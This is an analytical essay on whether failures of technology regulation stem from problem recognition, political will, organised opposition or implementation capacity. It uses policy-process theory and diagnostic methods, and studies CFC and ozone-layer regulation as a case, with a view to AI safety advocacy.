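# Problem recognition or implementation capacity: what limits technology regulation, and what follows for AI safety advocacy

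## How a technology risk becomes an enforced rule, and where it can fail

Technology regulation uses law to limit the harm that new products, industrial processes and lines of research can do. It often comes late, and sometimes it fails altogether. One possible cause is a failure of problem recognition, in which officials with the power to act did not accept in time, or at all, that a condition was a problem calling for government action. Another is a lack of implementation capacity, in which officials accepted the problem but did not have the staff, money, expertise, data and legal powers to turn a law into rules that people obey. Advocates for artificial intelligence (AI) safety need to know which of these problems they face. Briefing legislators on the dangers of AI achieves little if they are already worried and no agency could carry out the law they would pass. Nor does it help much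 to build up an agency's technical staff when nobody in power sees a reason to give the agency a mandate.

Four earlier technologies offer evidence. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them thirteen years later. Also in 1974, biologists who had learned to move genes between species paused some of their own experiments before anyone had shown that the work did harm. On internet privacy, the European Union adopted a general law, while the US Congress debated one for more than two decades without passing one. Privately traded financial derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, stayed largely outside US regulation until after the 2008 crisis, although one federal regulator had asked ten years earlier whether they needed rules.

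Organised opposition by firms, agencies or parties is a possible alternative to recognition and capacity as an explanation in all four. It can stop a law that officials want and could carry out.

### Five stages

Political scientists usually divide policymaking into phases. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, separates agenda-setting and adoption from implementation and evaluation, and notes that there is often a gap between the policy a government adopts and the results it gets. Van Meter and Van Horn (1975), in *The Policy Implementation Process*, say implementation starts only once a legislature has passed the law and committed the funds, or a court has ruled. For technology, it helps to make two further distinctions. Problem recognition should be separated from agenda-setting, because officials may accept that a problem exists and never find time for it. Rule-writing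 should be separated from enforcement, because writing detailed rules takes scientists, economists and lawyers, while enforcing them takes inspectors, data and credible penalties.

| Stage | What has to happen | What failure looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition | Officials with power to act accept that a condition calls for government action | The evidence stays among specialists, or officials regard the matter as somebody else's business |
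| Agenda-setting | The problem wins a share of decision-makers' limited attention | Officials agree that it is serious, and no committee schedules it |
| Enactment | A legislature passes a law, or governments conclude a treaty | The bill stalls, meets a veto, or passes with exemptions that empty it |
| Rule-writing | An agency turns general duties into specific requirements | Deadlines slip; thresholds come out vague, arbitrary or already out of date |
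| Enforcement | Inspectors find breaches, and penalties change behaviour | Firms ignore the rule, or comply only on paper |

Real cases do not follow the order of this table. Advocates often draft a solution years before officials notice the problem, and an enforcement scandal can send a settled issue back to the legislature. A failure may also appear at a different stage from the one that caused it. For example, an agency may write a vague rule because legislators could not agree and passed a vague law.

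### What counts as failure

A regulatory system fails when it does not control a serious harm that it could have reduced at acceptable cost. It also fails when its rules cost more than the harm they prevent, or apply to the wrong target. Margan writes in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for the American Academy of Actuaries, that regulators who rush to write rules for an immature technology may regulate too little or too much.

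Nuclear power shows why the definition should include excessive precaution. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, counts nuclear power among the successes of risk management because engineers and regulators built layers of precaution into the equipment, training and operating routines. But the article also says the industry may have too much precaution, including controls that cost too much or do not work. It estimates that respiratory illness due to coal-fired power killed 13,200 people in the US in 2010. When an overly expensive safety rule keeps a reactor from opening and a coal plant runs instead, some of those deaths result from the rule. Rules can also miss their target. According to the article, new techniques easily got around attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

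An overly strict rule, like a missing one, can result from a failure of recognition or of capacity. Officials may have misjudged the danger, or an agency may have written a broad rule because it had too few experts to write a more precise one.

### Why officials notice some problems and not others

The standard account comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed people working on US health and transport policy and published the results in 1984. Kingdon described three streams that run through government in parallel. In the problem stream, officials become convinced that a condition needs attention, often because of a statistic, a complaint or a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups draft and revise proposals. In the politics stream, elections, shifts in public mood and interest-group pressure change what officials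 are willing to do. Major change becomes possible in a policy window, a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide.

The streams move at different speeds. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that officials can turn to a new problem quickly, but a proposal for major change takes far longer because specialists have to work out whether it is feasible, what it would cost and whether politicians could accept it. Most windows close before anyone uses them, so experienced advocates prepare solutions in advance and wait. Cairney and Zahariadis add that officials may give a problem sustained attention only when they know that a solution already exists. This blurs the line between recognition and capacity, because a government with no workable means of control can appear not to have noticed the risk.

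Kingdon's original theory covered only how issues reach the policy agenda. Later work, which Signé reviews, adds a second "decision window", in which veto powers and party numbers help determine whether a proposal becomes law.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied why policy stays put for decades and then changes all at once. In their theory, punctuated equilibrium, a legislature can attend to only a few prominent issues at a time and leaves the rest to small communities of specialists. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) call such a community a policy monopoly when a single interest dominates it and a simple, attractive public image protects the arrangement. US civilian nuclear power had this kind of monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse after opponents raised images of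 danger and environmental damage.

Once outsiders join in, change becomes self-reinforcing. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it peaked together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The institutions created in such a burst tend to outlast public attention. The theory also implies that a well-documented technology risk can go unregulated for a long time, because the specialists who know most about it may have the least interest in publicising it.

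A sudden, visible event such as an accident, known as a focusing event, can draw attention to a problem. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) reserves the term for events that are rare and harmful, strike a particular community, and become known to officials and the public at the same time. Such events do not guarantee regulation. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that they led to different kinds of politics. Outrage over the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, whose effects were invisible, had less concrete results, and Birkland notes that the politics of nuclear power were already highly polarised.

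Congress had evidently known about oil spills throughout those fourteen years. The accident gave it a reason to end the deadlock, so a law that follows a disaster is poor evidence that officials had been unaware of the danger.

Public concern also influences officials on some issues but not others. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff, who found that public attention to AI on social media influenced US policymakers' agendas when the discussion was about economics, but not when it was about ethics.

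### Why a law can fail after it passes

Najam (1995), in *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation*, reports that early students of government assumed officials would carry out a policy more or less automatically once their superiors had announced it. The best-known challenge to this assumption came from Pressman and Wildavsky (1984), in *Implementation*, first published in 1973. They studied a US Economic Development Administration project to create permanent jobs for minorities in Oakland, California, by funding a hangar and a terminal. According to O'Toole (2011), in *The EDA in Oakland*, the agency had its money, local leaders seemed to favour the plan and there was little conflict. Several years later, almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed the everyday difficulty of getting approvals from many separate participants and of keeping the parties to their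 agreements.

They illustrated the point with a programme that needs 70 clearances, each independent of the others and 99% likely. The chance of getting all 70 is 0.99^70, or about 49%. If each clearance is 95% likely, the chance falls below 3%. A programme will therefore probably fail even if nearly everyone whose approval it needs supports it.

*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found no empirical basis for the calculation's probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case of implementation. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a single refusal is final. If officials may try once more after each refusal, at the same odds, the chance of obtaining all 70 clearances at 95% each rises from under 3% to about 84%. Combining the clearances into ten packages, each 95% likely to pass, gives about 60% even without retries. The number of approvals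 still matters, but so does the ability to ask again, which takes staff and time. The revised argument therefore supports capacity as an explanation better than the original calculation did.

The Oakland case separates the effects of limited capacity from those of opposition about as cleanly as a real case can. But Oakland was a spending programme, and nobody stood to lose much from it. A regulator deals with firms that profit from delay, so the approvals it needs are unlikely to fail at random.

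State capacity, a government's general ability to carry out its decisions, can mislead when the question is whether it can implement a particular law. A state that collects taxes efficiently may employ nobody who can audit a bank's derivatives. Najam goes further and doubts that "governmental capacity" explains much within a country, because the state consists of many agencies and actors whose interests often conflict. Implementation capacity, the part of state capacity that bears on one law, is a more useful measure because an investigator can count the inspectors and read the statute.

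### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge linked the two explanations by arguing that the obstacle to control changes as a technology matures. Early on, governments could easily change its course, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what the change should be. If governments wait until the harms are plain, people will have built businesses, jobs and habits around the technology, making control expensive and contentious.

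A diagnosis of what limits regulation should therefore say what period it covers. The main obstacle to regulating a technology may be poor recognition of its risks in the fifth year and something quite different in the twentieth, so a campaign that would have worked early on may be useless later.

The nature of that later obstacle is less clear than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats control as a mixture of technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. That definition covers both a shortage of inspectors and a hostile industry, although more inspectors would not make an industry less hostile. In Collingridge's own account, the obstacle is largely the constituencies that have grown up around the technology, so it is more a problem of opposition than of implementation capacity. Some firms create that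 obstacle on purpose. Margan describes companies that enter a market where the law is unclear or unfavourable, grow fast, and then use their customers as a lobby, a practice nicknamed "Travis's law" after the former Uber chief executive Travis Kalanick.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* also describes exceptions to the dilemma. A new technology often does harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant, in which case regulators can foresee the damage. The article finds that a newly discovered mechanism of harm predicts delay better than a new technology does. Research is easier to control than products, because public funders can attach conditions to their grants and the researchers mostly know one another. Advocates of controls on ordinary pollution often lose the first round or two, but time can help them, because the damage becomes harder to dismiss and engineers show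 that the controls are affordable. This pattern is nearly the opposite of what Collingridge expected, and it probably holds only where harm builds up gradually and early failures to control it can still be corrected.

### Knowing, caring and agreeing

People say a government is "failing to act" when any of three separate conditions is missing. Knowing is problem recognition. Caring is political will, or how much decision-makers are ready to spend or risk to solve a problem they already recognise. Agreeing means that enough of the people whose consent a law requires will give it. A health minister may fully accept that a chemical causes cancer and still rank it below hospital waiting lists. Another may put the chemical first and draft a sound bill, but lose the vote because the chemical's manufacturers have allies on the committee. A better scientific briefing would help neither minister,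 because both already know about the danger.

Political will and organised opposition are easy to confuse because each offsets the other. Political will is roughly how much difficulty officials are willing to face to pass a law, and organised opposition increases that difficulty. The Exxon Valdez spill seems to have strengthened political will, making members of Congress willing to face difficulty they had avoided for fourteen years.

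Research on implementation supports distinguishing these factors after a law has passed, too. Najam summarized the literature in five variables, three of which match the distinctions here: the commitment of the people who carry out a policy, their administrative capacity, and the "clients and coalitions" whose interests the policy helps or threatens. The other two are the policy's content and its institutional context.

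Opposition can operate at any of the five stages, and it often looks like ignorance or incapacity. Cairney and Zahariadis recall classic studies of how powerful groups kept disputes off the agenda by crowding out debate with lesser issues or by persuading people that a problem was not the government's business. Interests that stand to lose can also attack recognition directly. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, material and ideological interests fabricated most of the supposed scientific controversy over climate change. An observer who took that controversy at face value would blame ignorance. After a law passes, legislators who could not defeat it can refuse to fund the agency responsible for it, which makes the agency look incapable. To find the binding constraint, the factor whose relaxation would improve the outcome most, an analyst therefore has to ask who produced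 the doubt or the lack of funding, and whether anyone gained by it.

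## How to tell which constraint binds

Nobody can directly observe which constraint binds, because that depends on what would have happened under different conditions. An analyst can still narrow the possibilities by estimating the chance of success at each stage, looking for signs of shortages, and then checking each explanation against a timeline of events.

### Step one: write out the chances

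A government controls a risk effectively only if officials recognise it, a law passes and the law works. Let *r* be the chance that officials with power to act recognise the problem, *e* the chance that a law passes once they have recognised it, and *c* the chance that agencies implement the law effectively once it has passed. The chance of overall success, *S*, is then

*S* = *r* × *e* × *c*

Agenda-setting and enactment both fall under *e*, and rule-writing and enforcement under *c*. Political will and organised opposition mainly affect *e*. Zeckhauser (1981) took a similar approach to environmental policy in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, where the chance of adoption depends on who gains, who loses and by how much. Unlike the calculation with 70 clearances, the formula does not require the stages to be independent, because *e* and *c* are each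 conditional on success at the previous stage.

Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 0.8, *e* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.2. The table shows the effect of adding 0.1 to one factor at a time, first if *S* is the product of the three and then if *S* is the smallest of them.

| Change | *r* | *e* | *c* | *S* as the product | *S* as the smallest factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.048 | 0.2 |
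| Add 0.1 to recognition | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.054 | 0.2 |
| Add 0.1 to enactment | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.064 | 0.2 |
| Add 0.1 to implementation | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.3 |

Writing out the product is useful because people are bad at guessing it. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked people for the chance that three independent events would all happen. Fewer than half consistently gave an answer no higher than the chance of the least likely event. Someone who hears 80%, 30% and 20% may well think the combined chance is moderate, when it is below 5%.

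When *S* is a product, the gain from improving one factor depends on the other two. Adding 0.1 to *r* raises *S* by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.006, while adding 0.1 to *c* raises it by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.024. The same addition therefore helps most where the chance is lowest, but adding it to either of the other factors also helps. When *S* is the smallest factor, better recognition and easier enactment achieve nothing until *c* rises. Once *c* reaches 0.3 it ties with *e*, and any further progress requires improving both. This version makes more sense if the numbers are levels of protection rather than chances. For example, a regulator with only enough staff to inspect a fifth of all factories can't inspect more of them just because the law covers more.

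*Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (Bednar, 2025) provides some evidence on which version is more realistic. The study followed 5,161 US federal rulemakings that 152 agencies began in the first terms of George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump. It measured each agency's capacity by the size, expertise and experience of its policymaking staff before the president took office. At any given time, an agency one standard deviation above average in capacity was 57% more likely to complete a pending rule, and one that was a standard deviation below was about 26% less likely. Presidential control, meaning how easily the president could direct an agency, helped capable agencies complete rules but made no meaningful difference in weak ones.

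That result looks more like the smallest-factor version, but the evidence is weak. Bednar's statistical model already multiplies the effects of control and capacity, so the result favors the smallest-factor version only if control loses more of its effect in weak agencies than multiplication implies. It did in the full sample. In the sample limited to executive agencies, the estimates had the opposite sign and were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, possibly because those agencies differ less in independence. Multiplying the factors is therefore a reasonable default, and the smallest-factor version serves as a warning about cases where one factor is close to zero.

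So far the arithmetic has assumed that adding 0.1 is equally easy everywhere, which is rarely true. Anyone with a limited budget should compare the gain per dollar. In the example, improving capacity is the best use of money only if it costs less than four times as much as the same improvement in recognition, and less than one and a half times as much as the same improvement in enactment. If an extra 0.1 costs $1 million for recognition, $2 million for enactment and $6 million for capacity, the gains per million dollars are 0.006, 0.008 and 0.004. Enactment is then the best use of money, even though capacity is the binding constraint.

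The answer can also change if *c* depends on political will, because a government that cares about a law will pay for the agency that carries it out. A campaign that strengthens political will might raise *e* from 0.3 to 0.4 and *c* from 0.2 to 0.25. *S* would then be 0.08, more than the 0.072 from adding 0.1 to capacity alone. The campaign raises *S* more than the capacity increase does if it raises *c* by more than 0.025. An analyst who looked only at where the policy failed would blame capacity and miss the better remedy.

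But legislators may pass a law without being willing to fund it. US federal spending has grown by more than 500% since 1960 and the federal workforce by only 17%, and Bednar finds it puzzling that Congress keeps giving agencies authority without the resources to use it. Capacity can also affect enactment. High-capacity agencies proposed about nine more significant rules per presidential term than agencies of average capacity, which fits the idea that presidents prefer to act where they expect to succeed. Compromise can raise one factor while lowering another. If exemptions make a law easier to pass, lifting *e* to 0.5, but reduce *c* to 0.1, *S* falls from 0.048 to 0.04.

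Alexander's objection to the clearance calculation also applies here, because any figures for a real technology would be guesses. The formula helps show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but evidence about which factor is low has to come from other sources.

### Step two: look for the four signs

Development economists face a similar problem when a country has bad roads, weak schools and expensive credit all at once. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argued against giving such a country a long list of reforms, because its administrative and political resources are limited and many of the reforms may not address what is holding growth back. In their model, each distortion has a multiplier, λ, equal to the welfare gained by reducing that distortion slightly, ignoring any effect on the others. The most binding constraint is the one with the largest λ. In the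 invented example, the equivalent figures are 0.06 for recognition (*e* × *c*), 0.16 for enactment (*r* × *c*) and 0.24 for implementation (*r* × *e*).

The full effect of a reform also includes its interactions with other distortions, which can turn a gain into a loss. Hausmann and colleagues think these interactions are nearly impossible to work out in advance, so they advise reformers to start where the direct effect looks large. They also warn that the biggest distortion may not be the most binding. For example, a very high tax on foreign borrowing matters little if few firms want to invest. Likewise, a tiny inspectorate may be a regulatory system's most obvious defect but not the one that limits it most.

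Their comparison of Brazil and El Salvador shows how to tell whether a shortage is limiting growth. Both countries saved little in the 1990s. Credit in Brazil was extremely expensive, with a real overnight interest rate above 30% in 1998, and the country had already borrowed heavily abroad. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries, and investment did not rise when Salvadorans abroad began sending home much more money. The shortage of savings therefore seems to have limited growth only in Brazil.

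*Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) sets out four signs of a binding constraint, adapted from *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008). The scarce factor should have a high price, or a high shadow price, which is an estimate of what it is worth when the market price is missing or misleading. Investment or growth should change when the supply of the factor changes. People should be making an effort to get around the shortage. The firms that do well should be those that need little of the factor.

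Regulation has no market prices for most of what it uses, so the signs need some translation.

| Sign | If recognition binds | If organised opposition binds | If implementation capacity binds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High shadow price | Scientists spend years trying to get a hearing from officials | Sponsors give up large exemptions to win each vote | Posts stay empty for months, and contractors charge far more than civil-service pay |
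| Outcome moves when the constraint is relaxed | A bill advances soon after officials see new evidence, with the same parties in power | A bill passes soon after its main opponent changes sides or loses a veto | Inspections and compliance rise after a budget increase, under an unchanged law |
| People work around it | Researchers restrict their own work or take their warnings to the press | Officials use old statutes, or states act on their own | The agency borrows experts or relies on companies to test themselves |
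| Survivors need little of it | Only harms that anyone can see become subject to rules | Only rules that cost no powerful group much get through | Bans and simple labels last, while rules that need technical audits go unenforced |

Prices can easily mislead about which constraint binds. Santos and Hani point out that interest-rate ceilings and subsidised electricity tariffs keep observed prices low even when credit or power is scarce. Civil-service pay scales do the same, so a government chemist's salary is a poor measure of how badly the government needs chemists. Vacancies and contractors' fees are better indicators. Headcount is a poor one, since an agency may have few experts because nobody in power has asked it to do work that requires them, just as low schooling may reflect employers' weak demand for skills.

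A change in the outcome after a constraint loosens is the most direct of the four signs, but also the easiest to misread, because several things tend to change at once. A scandal, for example, can bring an agency more money and a stronger mandate in the same month. Changes that affect only one factor, such as a government-wide hiring freeze that applies regardless of what each agency regulates, are the most informative.

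The same workaround can point to different constraints. A president may issue an executive order because Congress will not pass a bill, which suggests opposition or weak political will. But Bednar notes that presidents may also use executive orders and guidance because an agency lacks the capacity to complete a formal rule. An analyst has to find out which obstacle the president was avoiding.

The binding constraint can also change over time. The Dominican Republic grew quickly for more than a decade after fairly modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues suggest that the country had got around its original constraint, and that its weak institutions became a bigger obstacle as it grew. In regulation, passing a long-blocked law may reveal that no agency is ready to enforce it, but that would not show that capacity had been the binding constraint all along.

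*Constraints to growth*, Mercer-Blackman's critical article on the method's use at development banks, argues that the method seldom yields priorities in practice, because someone can show that almost any issue is a major constraint in some context. This objection is probably even stronger for regulation, where the evidence is less numerical and close comparisons are rare. Santos and Hani partly answer it by arguing that a factor binds only relative to the others. Anyone who looks only for capacity problems will find some, since no agency has all the staff it wants. The signs are informative only if the analyst looks for those that each explanation predicts and one explanation fits the evidence clearly better than the rest.

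### Step three: date the stages and test the explanations

The next step is to build a timeline of the first credible warning, the first record of an official with power accepting that government should act, the first formal proposal, the passage of the law, the final rule and the first penalty. The longest gap is the natural place to start, but judging whether a gap is long requires a baseline. In the rulemakings that Bednar studied, the average time from a published proposal to a final rule was about ten months. That figure underestimates the length of the whole process, because it leaves out drafting before the proposal and stops counting unfinished rules at the end of the president's term. Even so, a US rule that stays at the proposal stage for five years needs an explanation.

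A short gap does not prove that implementation went well. The Environmental Protection Agency once had to correct a rule on kiln emissions because a faulty formula implied that a person could safely eat 4.4 pounds of hazardous residue a day. The first Trump administration's rules fared badly in court, even though it completed about 68% of the rules it proposed, a higher share than the Bush or Obama administrations in Bednar's data.

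Dates show where a delay occurred. To find out why, political scientists use process tracing, which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. Its two main tests are the hoop test and the smoking-gun test. A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. If the evidence is absent, the explanation is ruled out, but finding it does not prove the explanation. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would exist only if the explanation were true, so finding it confirms the explanation, though failing to find it does not disprove the explanation.

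Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, adds that passing a hoop test supports a claim more when the test is hard to pass. His example comes from Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen, who argued that women in the Indian state of Kerala had relatively high status. If so, women there should be relatively likely to read and to live long. Kerala passed this test and India as a whole failed it. Because few places as poor as Kerala would pass, the result supports the claim fairly strongly. By contrast, almost every technology law has some industry lobbyists against it, so finding a few is an easy test for the opposition explanation to pass and adds little support for it.

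Few tests in politics fit these definitions exactly. In 2019 Collier added a note recommending newer Bayesian methods, which treat the strength of a test as a matter of degree. A test's strength depends on how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under another. If a missed deadline has a 90% chance of occurring when capacity binds and a 60% chance when opposition binds, seeing one multiplies the odds in favour of capacity by only 1.5. If an internal memo has a 30% chance of turning up under one explanation and a 1% chance under the other, finding it multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 30.

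Each explanation should face at least one observation that would count heavily against it:

- Officials with power to act had already drafted a bill or proposed a rule. A failure of recognition cannot then explain any delay after that date.
- The firms, agencies and parties with something to lose dropped their resistance, and nothing happened for years. Organised opposition cannot explain those years.
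- The same agency, with the same staff and powers, finished an equally demanding rule for another industry on time. A lack of implementation capacity becomes hard to believe.
- Leaders risked a budget or a coalition on the law and still lost. Weak political will is then a poor explanation, and opposition a better one.

Smoking-gun evidence is rarer. The best evidence that opposition was the constraint would be a record from the time showing that a committee chair withdrew a bill with majority support at a trade association's request. For recognition, it would be a minute showing that the responsible minister read the evidence and decided that the matter was not the government's business. An agency's statement that it missed a deadline for lack of staff is weaker evidence of a capacity constraint than it looks, because agencies nearly always want more staff. Drèze and Sen made a similar point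 about the high level of reported illness in Kerala, which they thought reflected perception and communication as well as actual illness. A complaint about staffing is stronger evidence if the work speeds up after the agency hires people.

Evidence for one explanation is not always evidence against another. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, points out that mutually exclusive explanations are very rare in social science. Two causes may each contribute to a delay independently, or they may work together, as when industry lobbying succeeds because officials have no experts of their own to check the industry's figures. If the causes are independent, showing that one operated leaves the other untested. If they work together, removing either one might have changed the result.

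### Coding rules for the cases

A few fixed rules make it harder to fit each case to a favourite theory.

1. Code one policy decision over one stated period. If the constraint moved, split the period and code each part separately.
2. Date recognition from documents written at the time, since hindsight makes early warnings look clearer than they were. A warning from scientists does not count until an official with power accepts that government should act. If officials denied a problem in public while accepting it in private, count it as recognised.
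3. If a recognised problem did not become law, code organised opposition only when an identifiable group had something to lose and took a step that helped block the law. Otherwise, code weak political will or a crowded agenda.
4. Code implementation capacity only when the record identifies what was missing, such as inspectors, data or a legal power. This can apply before a law exists if officials held back because they had no workable means of control. Low staffing is not enough on its own.
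5. Where two explanations pass their tests, record both and say whether they were independent or reinforced each other. Then judge which one, if relaxed, would have improved the outcome most.
6. Call a finding strong if its main rivals failed a hoop test or it passed a smoking-gun test. Call it tentative if it rests only on the four signs or on the length of a gap.

An agency that someone has deliberately weakened is a separate case, because it lacks capacity for a political reason. Freeman and Jacobs (2021), in *Structural Deregulation*, describe how US presidents can weaken an agency without repealing any of its rules. They can leave leadership and other posts empty, move resources elsewhere, sideline experts, fill the agency's time with busywork and damage its reputation. Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan both used such methods, and Freeman and Jacobs (2025), in *President Trump's Campaign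 of 'Structural Deregulation'*, apply the idea to the second Trump administration. Repealing a rule, by contrast, is usually public and open to challenge in court.

A starved agency should be coded as organised opposition acting through implementation capacity if there is evidence that the cuts were meant to weaken it. Because the agency is short of staff, the four signs will point to capacity, but new money may last only until the same opponents take it away. Evidence of purpose could be that the people who made the cuts had opposed the agency's rules, that this agency lost more than others, or that someone involved explained the aim. During the first Trump administration, according to Bednar, the headquarters of the Bureau of Land Management lost 34% of its employees with at least 25 years' experience. One official described "an intentional effort to hobble" the agency, which suggests purpose,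 although the official had a stake in the dispute.

Cuts alone do not prove that anyone wanted a particular law to fail. In early 2025 a Justice Department lawyer told a federal judge that the branch that defends the government's policies had lost half its staff, while about 80 new lawsuits had arrived since the inauguration. The administration presumably did not intend to weaken the defence of its own policies. If cuts fall on agencies an administration favours as well as those it opposes, and no record ties them to the rule in question, the case should be coded as a lack of implementation capacity.

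## The ozone layer from 1974 to today

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them popular as refrigerants, solvents, foam-blowing agents and spray-can propellants. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that this stability was also what made them dangerous. CFCs would drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and free their chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone in a two-step cycle:

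Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine atom, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 nobody had observed any loss of ozone. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, so a government that waited for proof would face continuing damage for a long time afterwards.

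| Stage | United States | International |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First credible warning | June 1974 | June 1974 |
| Officials accept that governments should act | October 1976 | 1981, when treaty talks open |
| First formal proposal of controls | May 1977 | 1983, from the Nordic countries |
| Binding rule | March 1978 | September 1987 |

### An early ban and a long stall

The US moved quickly on spray cans, then the largest use of CFCs. A federal task force found cause for serious concern in 1975, and the National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory in September 1976. A month later the head of the Food and Drug Administration announced a phase-out of CFC propellants. Consumers had already begun to avoid them, and one large manufacturer, Johnson Wax, had stopped using them. Hydrocarbon propellants and pump sprays worked well and cost less. The final rule of March 1978 banned nearly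 all CFC aerosols, less than four years after the first warning. No constraint delayed the US for long in this period.

Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted aerosols, but other governments did less. The European Community, home to several large producers, decided in 1980 to cut aerosol use by 30% from its 1976 level and to cap production capacity. The cap was well above actual output, so production could keep growing.

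Then progress stopped. In October 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) floated a limit on all CFC production, including the refrigerants and solvents that had no easy replacement. Producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against it, and the Reagan administration shelved the idea after taking office in 1981. Scientific forecasts also became less frightening, as the National Academy's estimate of eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984.

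The stall in US policy from 1981 to 1983 seems to have come from weak political will, reinforced by industry opposition, though this finding is tentative. The falling estimates make poor recognition a plausible alternative. The EPA's 1980 proposal counts against that explanation, but less than it normally would, because the officials who made it soon left office and their successors were more sceptical. The better evidence is that a change of people restarted US policy without any new scientific alarm. William Ruckelshaus took over the EPA in 1983, and the US soon joined Canada and the Nordic countries in calling for international controls, while the forecasts were still falling. The case for organised opposition is firmer in Europe, where the British and French governments defended their producers' position in the talks and company executives sat on some national delegations.

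The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had opened those talks in 1981, and they produced the Vienna Convention in March 1985. It committed governments to cooperate on research, monitoring and data exchange but did not oblige them to cut anything (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026). The US and its allies had wanted every country to ban CFC aerosols, while the Europeans had wanted every country to cap production capacity. Each side proposed what it had already done at home, which would have cost its own industry little. The delegates could not choose between the two, so they agreed to aim for a binding protocol by 1987.

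### Did the ozone hole cause the Montreal Protocol?

Two months after the Vienna meeting, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. NASA satellite data soon showed that the loss covered the whole continent. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Popular accounts often say that the ozone hole led to the treaty.

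According to the two most detailed histories, negotiators of the Montreal Protocol deliberately set the Antarctic ozone hole aside. Richard Benedick, who led the US delegation, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that they did so because no model had predicted the hole and nobody could yet say what caused it. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suspected shifting winds or the solar cycle. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), reached the same conclusion from documents and interviews.

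The dates support them. The decision to seek a protocol by 1987 came before Farman's paper appeared. The aircraft flights that tied the hole to chlorine took place in August and September 1987, and the scientists released their first results two weeks after the Montreal meeting ended. Delegates did not have those results when they signed, so the hole fails a hoop test as the scientific basis for the treaty. Its cause is no longer in doubt. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) names man-made ozone-depleting substances as the primary cause.

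The ozone hole could still have influenced the talks as an image. Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that it created a sense of crisis, which made delegates readier to accept precautionary arguments, whatever they said about the hole officially. Her claim is hard to rule out, since the hole was in the newspapers throughout the talks. But the Protocol's terms count somewhat against it. They froze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels and then required a 50% cut by 1998, which is milder than one would expect from delegates who sensed a crisis over an entire continent. Demands for a complete phase-out became widespread only in 1988, after scientists had explained the hole.

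Parson and Benedick differ more over what did produce the agreement. For Parson, the decisive scientific event was an assessment by about 150 scientists, published in early 1986 by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), NASA and other bodies. It concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. Opponents of controls had previously been able to pick whichever national study suited them, and a single authoritative report made that harder. Benedick also credits the scientists, but he presents the treaty as insurance adopted under uncertainty, which still needed diplomats to bring it about.

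The US diplomacy Benedick describes was energetic. In November 1986 the US proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%. Its embassies lobbied dozens of governments, and bills in Congress threatened trade restrictions on countries that did not act. Some members of the administration tried to weaken the US position in the spring of 1987, but President Reagan overruled them. Benedick had an obvious interest in crediting US diplomacy, but other evidence shows that the US also had a domestic reason to push for international limits. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to regulate CFCs, and the settlement gave the agency until late 1987 to decide. American producers therefore faced a real prospect of rules that would not apply to their European competitors.

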